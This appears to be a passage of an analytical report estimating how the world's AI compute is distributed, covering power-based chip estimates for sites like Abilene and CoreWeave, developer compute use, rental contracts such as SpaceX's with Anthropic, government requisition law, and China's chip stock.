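The two overheads cover the processors, memory and networking that support each AI chip. Nvidia rates a B200 at 1,200 watts, and the overheads bring this to about 2,080 watts. A 103 MW building can therefore run about 49,500 B200s, or 125,000 H100e. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) gives 127,000 H100e per building, and a total of 1.02 million H100e on 824 MW for all eight buildings by November 2026. Only two buildings were running at the end of 2025, with 255,000 H100e between them, or just over 1% of the world total.

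Oracle later supplied a check on the power estimate. In September 2026 it told investors that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 MW, which is exactly 103 MW each. But the statement doesn't confirm the number of chips, which depends on the model installed. In Omaha, Google's first building has an estimated 40,000 H100e on 79 MW. The third, which opened two years later with newer TPUs, has 111,000 H100e on the same power.

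Satellite images don't show which chip models a site contains. When Epoch AI has no direct information, it assumes that the site contains whatever its owner was buying about three months earlier, according to the ownership database. Its survey of data centres is therefore not fully independent of the sales-based estimates. The ownership database also takes xAI's entry, and part of Amazon's, from the survey. Epoch AI uses only the independent parts of the ownership data to avoid circular reasoning, but the survey still can't serve as a separate check on xAI.

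Dates are another source of error. In spring 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Abilene had about 510,000 H100e in March, assuming four working buildings. It now thinks only two were running until late May, which halves the March figure. Even May may be too early, since Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* (2026) cites a statement by Crusoe that the third and fourth buildings were still not online in June.

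### CoreWeave's chips, estimated from its power

The neocloud CoreWeave has disclosed both its chips and its power, so the conversion can be tested on a whole company. According to Epoch AI, it had 53,000 chips and 70 MW at the end of 2023, and 250,000 chips and 360 MW a year later. The increase was 197,000 chips and 290 MW, or 1,472 watts per chip. Nearly all of the new chips must have been H100s or H200s, because CoreWeave didn't deploy Blackwells until early 2025. Nvidia's server specifications, with 14% added for other equipment, give 1,454 watts per chip.

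The two results come from different sources and differ by only about 1%, which is good evidence for the method. The close match also supports Epoch AI's assumption that CoreWeave reports IT power. If the company's figure included cooling, the power per chip should have been noticeably higher.

For 2025 CoreWeave disclosed only its power, which reached 420, 470, 590 and 850 MW at the end of successive quarters. To divide the 490 MW added that year among chip models, Epoch AI assumed that CoreWeave bought the same mix as Nvidia's other customers outside China. It also assumed a delay between sale and installation that shrank from three months early in the year to about five weeks at the end. At 2,080 watts per B200 and 2,258 per B300, the 490 MW would run about 247,000 chips, or 532,000 H100e. Adding about 249,000 H100e from earlier years gives 781,000 H100e deployed. Including chips waiting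 for power at the end of the year, CoreWeave's total holding comes to about 852,000 H100e.

The 90% interval for the deployed chips, 758,000 to 805,000, looks too narrow. If all the chips added in 2025 had been Hoppers, the 490 MW would have run only 333,000 H100e, for a total of 582,000. If they had all been B200s, the total would have been nearly 840,000. Neither extreme is likely, but CoreWeave specialises in AI, and its mix of chips could easily have differed from the average customer's.

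In one of two checks on the chip count, Epoch AI calculated what the chips would earn if customers rented them 80% of the time, at $2 an hour for a Hopper and $3 for a Blackwell. The answer was $4.93 billion, compared with actual revenue of $5.1 billion. But the same fleet would have earned about $5.5 billion if rented 90% of the time, and $4.3 billion if rented 70% of the time, so a moderate error in the chip count could easily go unnoticed.

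For the second check, Epoch AI divided Abilene's 510,000 H100e by 590 MW to get 864 H100e per MW, then multiplied this by CoreWeave's 850 MW. The result, 734,000 H100e, is only 6% below the main estimate of 781,000. However, the 590 MW seems to be total facility power, when the calculation should use IT power. Four buildings at 147 MW of total facility power each make 588 MW, while their IT power is 412 MW in Epoch AI's current figures. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* warns that reports of these sites' capacities have been inconsistent. With IT power, the ratio is about 1,240 H100e per MW, and CoreWeave would have 1.05 million H100e, 35% more than the main estimate.

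That comparison isn't fair either, because Abilene has only Blackwells and much of CoreWeave's capacity is older. Applying the corrected ratio only to the 490 MW added in 2025 gives 606,000 H100e, or 855,000 with the earlier chips. This is 9% above the main estimate of 781,000, and any Hoppers that CoreWeave added in 2025 would explain part of the difference. The main estimate therefore holds up reasonably well, but it closely matched 734,000 largely by luck, because two errors offset each other. Using facility power made the ratio too low, and applying a Blackwell site's ratio to older chips made the result too high.

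Even a correct version of this check would provide only limited evidence, because both methods start from CoreWeave's own figure of 850 MW and use the same estimates of how much power a Blackwell draws. If CoreWeave had overstated its power, both results would be too high and would still agree. However, an error in Nvidia's total sales wouldn't affect the estimate, because it uses the mix of chips Nvidia sold but not the number.

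### Images that contradicted announcements

Many of the figures in these calculations come from company statements, and some of the figures are wrong. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images of two sites with public claims about them.

One is a 100 MW data centre that the developer Khazna is building in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Khazna announced in October 2024 that construction had begun, and a satellite image from the day before the announcement supports this. On 21 April 2025 it announced that the "steel structures" were complete. But an image from 3 April shows that builders hadn't finished the foundations, and the metal framework was only nearing completion in August. The study acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". Khazna's schedule was also unrealistic.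 It first promised the site would be operating by the third quarter of 2025, then gave December 2026 for the initial phase.

The other site is xAI's Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee, where xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines. Aerial photographs taken in the spring of 2025, on a flight made for that purpose, showed 35. The study argues that satellite images could have shown the same thing. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and an October image shows 12.

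An analyst who trusted Khazna's first schedule would have counted too many chips, because the building wasn't finished. Trusting the Memphis permits would have led to an underestimate of the power available to xAI, and so of its chips. Satellite images correct both mistakes, but with a wide margin of error. Epoch AI's calculations for Colossus ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, against an expected 300 MW.

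The Federation of American Scientists also found that images are much better for following a known site than for finding a new one. Large data centres can look like other industrial buildings, and small ones may occupy offices or existing factories. Sites that a government hides would be even harder to find.

### How a partial list distorts shares

Epoch AI's survey covered 13 large sites in the United States when it opened in November 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) put their compute at 2.5 million H100e, about 15% of the roughly 15 million then delivered worldwide. The 15% figure is out of date, though people still quote it. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives 44% across 86 sites in September 2026, and by 3 December the figure was 46%, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. By the central estimate, more than half of the world's AI compute is still outside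 the survey.

The missing sites are not a random sample. Epoch AI gives priority to large data centres, mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024, and knows the United States best. An owner with many small or old sites would seem to have a smaller share than it really has. If a holder's true share is s, and a list covers a fraction a of its chips and a fraction b of everyone else's, its share of the list is:

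listed share = s × a ÷ [s × a + (1 − s) × b]

The listed share is right only when a and b are equal. Suppose a company owns half of the world's AI compute, and the list includes 4% of its chips but 20% of everyone else's. Its listed share would be 0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.10), or about 17%, even though it is at the threshold of a majority.

Those coverage rates are realistic for an earlier Epoch AI list, the source of a much-repeated claim that the United States has about 75% of the world's AI compute and China about 15%. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) calculated these shares by adding up the performance of known clusters in March 2025. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025) estimates that the list covered only 10% to 20% of the world's GPU cluster capacity. The list included between 20% and 37% of H100s, but less than 4% of Google's TPUs and about 2% of the Nvidia chips made for China.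 Coverage was 43% for Meta, 20% for Microsoft and 10% for Amazon's cloud division.

This matters most for Google, because TPUs make up nearly four-fifths of its compute. If a list included 4% of the TPUs, 20% of Google's other chips and 15% of everyone else's, Google's listed share at the end of 2025 would be about 14% instead of 25%.

The split between countries may be less distorted. *GPU clusters*, the page for Epoch AI's discontinued list, describes the overall distribution as "broadly representative". A comparison with figures from the research firm IDC suggests that the list covered 10% to 20% of Chinese capacity, the same range as for the world. But that range leaves room for large errors. If coverage was 10% in China and 20% elsewhere, China's true share was about 26%, and if the coverage rates were reversed, it was about 8%. The same calculation for the United States gives between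 60% and 86%, so the conclusion that most capacity was located there is fairly safe. Epoch AI's later sales-based figures, 72% for the United States and about 10% for China, are within these ranges.

People who repeat the figures often leave out the coverage and change the meaning. *The AI Weekly* (2026), from the large bank MUFG, reports that the United States "controls" 75% of "global frontier AI compute". *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an article on the OECD's AI website, attributes nearly three-quarters of the world's AI compute to US firms. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* counted clusters by location and warned readers not to infer ownership or access from location.

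Even a complete list of sites would leave the owners of some chips unknown. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) covers a 221 MW site in Inner Mongolia with an estimated 123,000 H100e. It lists the chips as "possibly" owned by ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, because images of cooling equipment don't show who owns the chips inside.

### National electricity statistics

Electricity figures for whole countries cover data centres that no list of sites includes, but they don't separate AI from other computing. *Moving bits instead of watts* (2026) puts the world's data centre consumption in 2024 at about 415 terawatt-hours, an average of 47 GW. The United States used about 45% of this, China 25% and Europe 15%. AI accounted for only a small part. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), the AI chips sold by late 2025 needed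 a little over 10 GW at full power. Epoch AI finds that AI data centres typically use 60% to 80% of their capacity, so these chips would use about 6 to 8 GW on average. China's 25% therefore mostly reflects ordinary computing.

A gigawatt also supports different amounts of compute in different countries. Huawei's Horinger site has about 81,000 H100e on 170 MW of IT power, or 480 H100e per MW, while Abilene has about 1,240 H100e per MW. Shares based on electricity alone would make China's AI compute look much larger than it is.

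National figures are most useful for ruling out very large errors. Suppose China had held 10 million H100e at the end of 2025, half of the estimated world total. At Horinger's efficiency, the chips would need 21 GW of IT power. Running at 70% of capacity, with 30% added for cooling and other loads, they would draw an average of 19 GW. All of China's data centres averaged about 12 GW in 2024, so it is very hard to believe that China had that much compute in Huawei chips. With chips as efficient as Abilene's, the average would be about 7 GW, still more than half of what China's data centres used in 2024.

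Smaller errors would not show up in total data centre electricity use. One million H100e equals 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. At Abilene's efficiency, it would draw about 0.7 GW on average, only 1.5% of the electricity the world's data centres used in 2024. That is also about a tenth of one year's growth in their use, if it rises to 945 terawatt-hours by 2030 as *Moving bits instead of watts* reports.

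## Who controls chips that one company owns and another uses?

In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, the xAI data centre in Memphis. By then SpaceX owned xAI. The site's chips, equivalent to about 280,000 H100s, count as SpaceX's in a table of owners and as Anthropic's in a table of users. Who controls them depends on the contract, especially on how soon SpaceX could take them back.

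The choice between counting chips by owner and by user matters most for OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all their chips. Each has almost no chips in a table of owners, although each probably uses more than a million H100e. Counting by owner overstates the compute of Google's and Meta's AI laboratories, which get only part of their companies' chips. In September 2026, Epoch AI published estimates of chip use by five developers at the end of 2025.

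| Developer | AI compute its company owned | AI compute it used (median) | 90% interval | Share of running compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | very little | 1.74 million H100e | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 5 million H100e | 1.58 million H100e | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | very little | 1.19 million H100e | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 2.3 million H100e | 1.00 million H100e | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
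| SpaceXAI (then xAI) | about 0.55 million H100e | 0.62 million H100e | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

The last column divides each median by 16 million H100e, the amount probably running at the time, because a developer can't use chips that nobody has installed yet.

### How Epoch AI estimates use

Of the five companies, only OpenAI has published its capacity as electrical power over several years. It had 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), there is a 90% chance that these figures refer to IT power. If they also include cooling and other loads, IT power is lower by a factor of 1.1 to 1.7. After a small allowance for other errors, the median estimate of IT power is 1.95 GW. Epoch AI then assumes that OpenAI installed the same mix of chips that Nvidia had sold a few months earlier, which gives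 1.74 million H100e.

OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion in 2025 provides a second estimate. Dividing it by typical rental prices gives 1.64 million H100e, 6% less than the first. For the end of 2024, however, the spending method gives 506,000 H100e and the power method 384,000, so the close match for 2025 may be partly luck.

The main figure for Anthropic comes from a rival, OpenAI, which told its investors in a memo that Anthropic had 1.4 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI uses a range of 1.0 to 1.9 GW because OpenAI may have been biased. Epoch assumes that about half of the power went to Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which provide about 750 H100e per MW, compared with about 980 for Anthropic's Nvidia and Google chips. The average is 865 H100e per MW, so 1,377 MW comes to 1.19 million H100e.

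Anthropic's spending suggests a smaller fleet. It reportedly paid $6.8 billion for cloud computing in 2025, 42% as much as OpenAI, but according to the memo it had about three-quarters of OpenAI's power. At OpenAI's cost per H100e, that spending would have paid for only about 0.7 million H100e, below the bottom of the interval. But Amazon's Indiana campus for Anthropic had about 470,000 H100e, and a site in Mississippi probably added 200,000. Anthropic also rented large numbers of Nvidia and Google chips, so the higher estimate is easier to believe. Its spending may have been low because it paid less per chip or added much of its capacity late in the year.

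For DeepMind, Epoch AI starts with the chips that Google owns and estimates that 3.42 million H100e of them were running. Google's finance chief has said that about half of the company's machine learning compute goes to its cloud business. Some of that half still serves DeepMind's work, because it runs Google's Gemini models for business customers. The calculation, using Epoch AI's median guesses for DeepMind's share of each half, is:

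DeepMind's compute = 3.42 million × (0.50 × 0.35 + 0.50 × 0.57) = about 1.6 million H100e

Hardly any direct evidence supports the 35% and 57% figures. If the true shares were 60% and 80%, near the top of Epoch AI's ranges, DeepMind would have had 2.4 million H100e and a clear lead over OpenAI. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training alone used about 40% of Google's compute. That estimate is hard to reconcile with the finance chief's statement, because DeepMind also needs chips to run Gemini for consumers.

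The problem is similar at Meta, where the systems that choose posts and advertisements also run on AI chips. Analysts on a podcast in mid-2025 put these systems' share at 50% to 60%. Epoch AI assigns Meta's AI laboratory a median of 52% of the company's running chips, with a range of 33% to 81%, and calls this choice "vibe-sy". It adds about 90,000 H100e for chips that Meta may have been renting from cloud companies.

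The estimate for SpaceXAI is the best supported. SpaceX is now a public company, and its statements about the two Colossus sites account for 554,000 H100e. The main doubts are how much xAI rented elsewhere and whether another 110,000 chips at Colossus 2 were running by the end of December. Epoch AI has published two medians, 615,000 and 635,000 H100e.

Cloud companies also sell access to these developers' models, and Epoch AI follows the developers' own accounts in deciding whether to count the chips used. Anthropic pays for the compute when a cloud company sells access to Claude, so it is included and makes up roughly 10% of Anthropic's total. OpenAI didn't pay for the chips that Microsoft used to sell OpenAI's models, so they are left out. Including them could raise OpenAI's total by as much as 25%, or about 0.4 million H100e. This is a reasonable rule about who pays, but it is a poor guide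 to control, because a developer may be unable to move either group of chips to its own research.

### A check from inside Anthropic

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* in December 2026 that public estimates of the compute used to train the company's models had typically been too high. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

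A training run is one job that uses part of a fleet of chips. At 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, 25,000 H100s would perform 10^26 operations in about four months. That many chips is roughly 2% of the fleet that Epoch AI estimates Anthropic had at the end of 2025. In a discussion of the statement on the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the commenter Vladimir Nesov lowered a guess for one family of Claude models from 50,000 H100s to about 25,000. This correction is large relative to the training run, but the chips involved are a tiny part of Anthropic's total.

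Developers use the rest of the fleet to serve customers and to prepare for the final training run. Denain and Wu explain in an analysis for Epoch AI that this preparation is long, and that it includes testing ideas, generating training data and training models that are never released. Epoch AI estimates fleet sizes from power and spending, so a mistake about training runs doesn't affect those estimates.

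Kaplan's statement therefore doesn't justify lowering the estimate of 1.19 million H100e, but it is a reason for caution about outside estimates in general. If analysts share a wrong assumption, their figures will all be off in the same direction, and averaging them won't remove the error.

### Did five developers use half of the world's compute?

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) concluded in May that the five developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The medians published in September add up to 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the 16 million running at the end of 2025. If the errors in the five estimates are independent, the top of a 90% interval for the sum would be about 7.5 million, or 47%.

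A longer delay between sale and installation would also raise the share. With a delay of six months instead of three, only about 12 million H100e would have been running. DeepMind and Meta would have had fewer working chips too, so the five developers' total would have fallen to about 5.6 million, or 47% of the smaller world total. The chips that cloud companies use to sell OpenAI's and Anthropic's models could add as much as five percentage points. The five developers' combined share was therefore likely, though not certainly, less than half, and it was divided among competitors.

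The developers' share has probably risen since then. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic reportedly planned to spend $6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, almost as much as in all of 2025. If both companies quadruple their compute in 2026, they will together have nearly 12 million H100e. If the world total reaches 50 million by the end of 2026, as roughly extrapolated, their share would be 23%, compared with 15% of all chips sold by the end of 2025.

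Epoch AI also considers a case in which the two companies together start with 20% of running compute and grow a third faster than the world each year. They would pass half in a little over three years, but outpacing the world's production of chips would become harder as their share grew. Epoch AI estimates that keeping up fourfold growth would then require spending on AI data centres to more than double every year.

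### Contracts can move control without moving chips

SpaceX's agreements with Anthropic changed considerably within a few months. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared the two companies' filings with the US securities regulator. In June SpaceX said that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 Nvidia chips at the two Colossus sites. After the first three months, either company could end the deal with 90 days' notice, so SpaceX could have had the chips back by early November. SpaceX told the regulator that the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" or used for its own models.

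Anthropic's filing in October described larger agreements, worth about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity. Neither company can give notice to end one agreement before January 2027 or the other before March 2027, so SpaceX can't end them before April and May 2027 respectively. The amended agreements gave Anthropic more control over the chips it was already renting, although SpaceX still owned them.

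The filings don't disclose how many chips the $3.1 billion pays for, but two earlier prices allow a rough estimate. The 325,000 chips in the June deal were probably equal to about 530,000 H100e. Google has agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 chips, or about 280,000 H100e if they are Blackwells. At those prices, Anthropic's payments would rent between 0.9 million and 1.3 million H100e. Epoch AI expects the two Colossus sites to have about 2.1 million H100e by early 2027, so Anthropic could be using around half of the AI compute that a table of owners would credit to SpaceX.

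Outsiders learned the new terms because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. SpaceX had argued that it didn't have to file the agreements themselves, and its later reports describe its cloud contracts without naming Anthropic. If both companies had been private, the public might not have found out about the change.

Owning chips also doesn't guarantee that the owner can use them well. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic...*, cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had trouble connecting Colossus 1 to its other data centres, partly because the chips didn't match. According to SpaceX's share prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), the company kept training its own model, Grok 5, at Colossus 2. But part of Colossus 2 now serves Anthropic, so even a single site may need to be divided among several users.

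### Joint ventures and mergers

Legal ownership can be just as hard to assign. Epoch AI notes that outside investors own part of some xAI data centres and will own part of Hyperion, a large site that Meta is building in Louisiana. Press reports in October 2025 described a plan for Colossus 2 in which a separate company, funded by investors, would buy Nvidia chips and lease them to xAI. The investors' company would own the chips, but xAI would decide what runs on them. When measuring control, it is sensible to count the chips as xAI's, even though an accountant might list them under another company.

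When SpaceX bought xAI in early 2026, it became the ultimate owner of xAI's chips, which stayed where they were. The deal hardly changed how concentrated AI compute was, because SpaceX had no comparable AI fleet of its own. A merger between two large holders would increase concentration much more. Google and Meta together owned about 7.3 million H100e at the end of 2025, or 36% of the world total, so even a merger of the two would have fallen well short of half. It would also have been public, because US law requires companies to notify the competition authorities of large mergers and wait for a review before completing them.

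Ordinary cloud contracts don't usually need such a review. A developer could in principle pass half of the world's compute by signing enough of them, and a table of chip owners would still show it with none. There would probably be some warning in its suppliers' accounts. In its annual report for the year to January 2026, Nvidia said that one "AI research and deployment company" had contributed a meaningful amount of its revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. OpenAI describes itself in the same words. Suppliers would find it difficult to leave a developer several times larger out of such reports, although they might not give its name or the number of chips it used.

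### What a government could order

Governments can also redirect private compute, within limits. In the United States, the most relevant law is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president require companies to accept contracts for national defence and fulfil them before other orders. The Act covers services and facilities as well as materials, so it could plausibly apply to rented computing. It also protects a company from damages if obeying an order makes it break another contract. A cloud company might therefore have to give the government capacity that a developer had already rented, and the developer would have little legal remedy.

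About 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 is in the United States, but the Defense Production Act doesn't clearly allow a president to take command of all of it. An order under the Act must serve national defence, which the Act defines broadly, and the company that receives the order keeps its chips. Before using the Act to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must find that the material is scarce and essential. The Act once included a power to requisition property, but Congress let it lapse in 1953. Most of the remaining powers also expire unless Congress renews them. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman couldn't seize steel mills without authority from Congress or the Constitution.

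The same Act can help the government find out who has the chips. In 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to use it to require companies to report the location and computing power of very large clusters. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

China's government has a more explicit power to take equipment, but only after a formal decision to mobilise. Under the National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010, the standing committee of the national legislature can order mobilisation when the country's sovereignty, unity, territory or security is threatened. If state reserves are inadequate, local governments can then requisition equipment and premises that companies own or use. They must return the property afterwards and compensate owners for losses. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 applies in peacetime and requires organisations to assist intelligence work, but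 it doesn't mention computing capacity, so it's unclear how many chips the government could demand under it.

Even if China's government requisitioned every AI chip in the country, it would control far less than half of the world's AI compute on current estimates. Chinese companies lawfully owned about 5% of that compute at the end of 2025, and about 10% of what chipmakers have sold since 2022 is in China. The chips that Chinese firms rent abroad would be harder to requisition, because they are in other countries and usually belong to foreign companies.

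## Why do estimates of China's lawful chip stock differ so much?

For the end of 2025, estimates of China's AI compute run from about 1 million to 2.8 million H100e, mainly because analysts count different chips. Epoch AI's figure of about a million covers chips that Chinese companies own lawfully. The 2.8 million comes from ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in a newsletter about Chinese technology. It adds smuggled chips and chips that Chinese firms rent abroad, and its 90% interval is 1.8 million to 4.8 million. These are its lawful parts:

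| Part of the stock | Estimate (H100e) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and AMD chips bought legally | 0.46 million | 0.395–0.57 million |
| Chips from Huawei and other Chinese makers | 0.90 million | 0.56–1.10 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 0.60–1.80 million |

In ChinaTalk's estimate, legal imports and Chinese-made chips come to 1.36 million H100e, or just under 7% of the world total of 20 million. That is about 0.3 million more than Epoch AI's figure, and nearly all of the difference is probably due to ChinaTalk counting a wider range of chips. Huawei's chips and the three Nvidia models sold only in China account for about 1.09 million. ChinaTalk also counts about 200,000 H100e from nine smaller Chinese makers and 85,000 from AMD and from Nvidia's older A100.

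### Legal imports

US export rules changed twice while Nvidia was selling AI chips to China, and each time Nvidia designed new chips to comply. The A800 and H800 were A100s and H100s with slower connections to other chips. The H20 had a much lower computing speed. ChinaTalk bases its counts largely on Epoch AI's data.

| Chip | Sold in China | Number of chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020–2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
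| A800 | 2022–2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| H800 | 2022–2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| H20 | 2024–2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
| AMD models | to 2025 | 35,500 | 22,000 |
| Total | | 1.97 million | 463,000 |

The H20 count is easy to check. Analysts cited by Reuters put 2024 shipments at about a million. Nvidia then sold $4.6 billion worth in the spring of 2025, which would be 350,000 to 460,000 more chips at Epoch AI's price range of $10,000 to $13,000 each. The sum is a little below ChinaTalk's 1.5 million. The A100 count is less certain, because Nvidia sold the same chip worldwide and analysts have to guess China's share. Epoch AI doubts that AMD ever shipped its main China model in large numbers, but removing AMD would lower the total by only 5%.

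These figures leave out any chips that the US government licenses for export in 2026. Epoch AI expected Nvidia to sell its H200 in China that year, but in the spring ChinaTalk found that orders for the H200 and AMD's MI325X were still waiting on regulators. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so it counts as one H100e. A million of them would more than triple China's legal imports but would be only 2% of a world total of 50 million H100e, the rough extrapolation for the end of 2026.

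### Huawei's output

Huawei doesn't publish how many Ascend AI chips it makes. Outside estimates for 2025 differ on both the total and the mix of two models, the 910B (about 0.35 H100e) and the more powerful 910C (about 0.77 H100e). Epoch AI compared figures from SemiAnalysis, the investment research firm Bernstein and the US Commerce Department before choosing its own. Converting them all to H100e at the same rates shows how much they differ in computing power.

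| Source | 910B | 910C | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | about 560,000 |
| Epoch AI | 200,000 | 600,000 | about 530,000 |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | about 390,000 |
| US Commerce Department | 200,000 in all | | 70,000–154,000 |

The Commerce Department may have counted only chips made entirely in China. That would exclude many chips, because a teardown of a 910C found silicon made in Taiwan by TSMC and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. Even so, the widest gap in the table is about half a million H100e, or 2.4% of the world total.

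For 2026, Epoch AI estimated output from the supply of parts. Each Ascend chip contains two logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating, and memory that feeds data to them. Whichever part runs out first limits production:

working dies = wafers × dies per wafer × yield

chips = the smaller of (working dies ÷ 2) and (memory supply ÷ memory per chip)

Yield is the share of dies that work. A single defect can ruin a die, so yield falls exponentially as dies get larger. A standard approximation is:

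yield = e^(−defects per cm² × die area in cm²)

The Chinese manufacturer SMIC keeps its defect rate secret, but hypothetical rates show how much it affects yield, the share of dies that work. A 910C die measures about 6.65 cm². With 0.1 defects per cm², 51% of the dies would work, and with 0.2 only 26% would. Dies for the newer Ascend 950 measure about 4 cm², and the same change would reduce their yield from 67% to 45%. Epoch AI thinks Huawei chose smaller dies because it would lose a smaller share of them to defects.

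Yield is probably not the tightest limit, however. SemiAnalysis calculated that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it made nothing else on its advanced lines. Memory is scarcer, especially high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which manufacturers build by stacking memory dies on top of one another. Epoch AI's median for 2026 is 1.5 million chips, grouped by where the memory comes from:

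- 750,000 of the 950PR, which uses a slower and more plentiful kind of memory
- 430,000 of the 910C, using HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled earlier
- 240,000 of the 950DT, using Chinese-made HBM
- 80,000 of the 950DT, using newly smuggled HBM

The stockpile is the least certain of these inputs, since nobody outside Huawei and its suppliers knows how much is left. The 430,000 910Cs that depend on it would provide nearly two-fifths of the year's estimated 880,000 H100e, which is more than their share of the chips, because a 910C has a higher rated speed than a 950. If Huawei had already used up its foreign memory in 2025, the estimate would fall to about 550,000 H100e.

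Estimates of Huawei's output have been too low before. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, called 800,000 chips in 2025 a "very aggressive" assumption, twice the highest public estimate it knew of. That figure is now Epoch AI's best estimate. But the Council calculated that even 2 million chips in 2026, a third more than Epoch AI expects, would provide only about 4% as much compute as Nvidia's sales that year.

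Better company accounts would narrow the range only a little. Cambricon, a smaller Chinese maker listed on the Shanghai stock exchange, publishes the number of units it sells. Epoch AI subtracted Cambricon's small chips for devices and arrived at 135,000 data centre chips for 2024 and 2025, compared with ChinaTalk's 170,000. Each chip equals about a quarter of an H100e, so the difference is only about 9,000 H100e.

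### What the H100e leaves out

The H20 makes up three-quarters of the chips that China imported legally but less than half of their H100e. Its peak speed is 15% of an H100's, yet according to ChinaTalk it is arguably better than the H100 for running finished models. A model first processes the whole request at once, which takes a lot of calculation. It then generates the answer piece by piece, and the chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory again for each piece, so the speed of this second stage depends mainly on how fast the memory can supply data. An H20's memory delivers about 4 terabytes a second, more than the H100's 3.35.

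Counting every H20 as a full H100 would add about 1.27 million H100 equivalents to China's lawful stock and raise China's share of the world total from just under 7% to about 12%. That would be reasonable for inference but would greatly overstate the H20's usefulness for training.

But the H100e probably overstates the computing power of Huawei's chips. Epoch AI thinks Ascend chips fall further short of their rated speed than Nvidia's do, because Huawei's software is less mature. Practitioners interviewed for Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* put Huawei's chips about two generations behind the leading ones, and one described them as "less than H100". If Huawei's chips did only half as much work as their ratings imply, China's lawful stock would be a quarter smaller.

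The H100e compares chips by their speed on 8-bit numbers, so it will understate Nvidia's lead as more developers run models on 4-bit numbers. Nvidia's B300 is about five times as fast as an Ascend 950 on 8-bit numbers but 6.75 times as fast on 4-bit numbers.

Jensen Huang has argued that China can make up for weaker chips by using more of them, a claim that ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* disputes. Huawei follows this strategy with its CloudMatrix system, which joins 384 chips with fast connections, while Nvidia's standard rack joins 72. But chips can work together only if they are in the same place. ChinaTalk reported that China added at least a million AI chips in 2024 but still had too little high-quality capacity, because companies and local governments had scattered chips among small, poorly run data centres. A count of chips also includes idle ones, and CAICT's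 *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告(2025年)* (2025), from a Chinese state research institute, found very uneven use, particularly at centres led by local governments and state-owned investors.

### China's official figure

In April 2026, China's industry ministry announced that the country had 1,882 exaflops of "intelligent computing" capacity at the end of March. One exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second. A *South China Morning Post* story, reprinted in The Star as *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026), compared this with the Top500, a public ranking of supercomputers. The ratio of 6,000 is not evidence of a vast hidden stock, because Chinese institutions have stopped submitting their best machines to the ranking and the ranking uses a more demanding kind of arithmetic. The story estimates that 1,882 exaflops would be 120 to 230 by the Top500's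 standard.

An analyst has to divide the official figure by the speed of an H100 to compare it with other estimates. That speed depends on the precision, meaning how many bits represent each number in the calculation. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, 989 trillion on 16-bit numbers and 67 trillion in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. The table also includes the official figure for the end of 2025, the same date as the 20 million world total.

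| Assumed precision | End of 2025: 1,590 exaflops | March 2026: 1,882 exaflops |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 0.80 million H100s | 0.95 million H100s |
| 16-bit | 1.6 million H100s | 1.9 million H100s |
| 32-bit | 24 million H100s | 28 million H100s |

Someone who read the 2025 figure as 32-bit would conclude that China had more AI compute than the entire world total. Even if they raised the world total to include that figure, China would appear to have 57%, with about 18 million H100e in other countries. The opposite mistake could hide a real majority. If a country with 12 million H100s truthfully reported 804 exaflops at 32-bit precision, a reader who assumed 16-bit would estimate that it had only 0.8 million.

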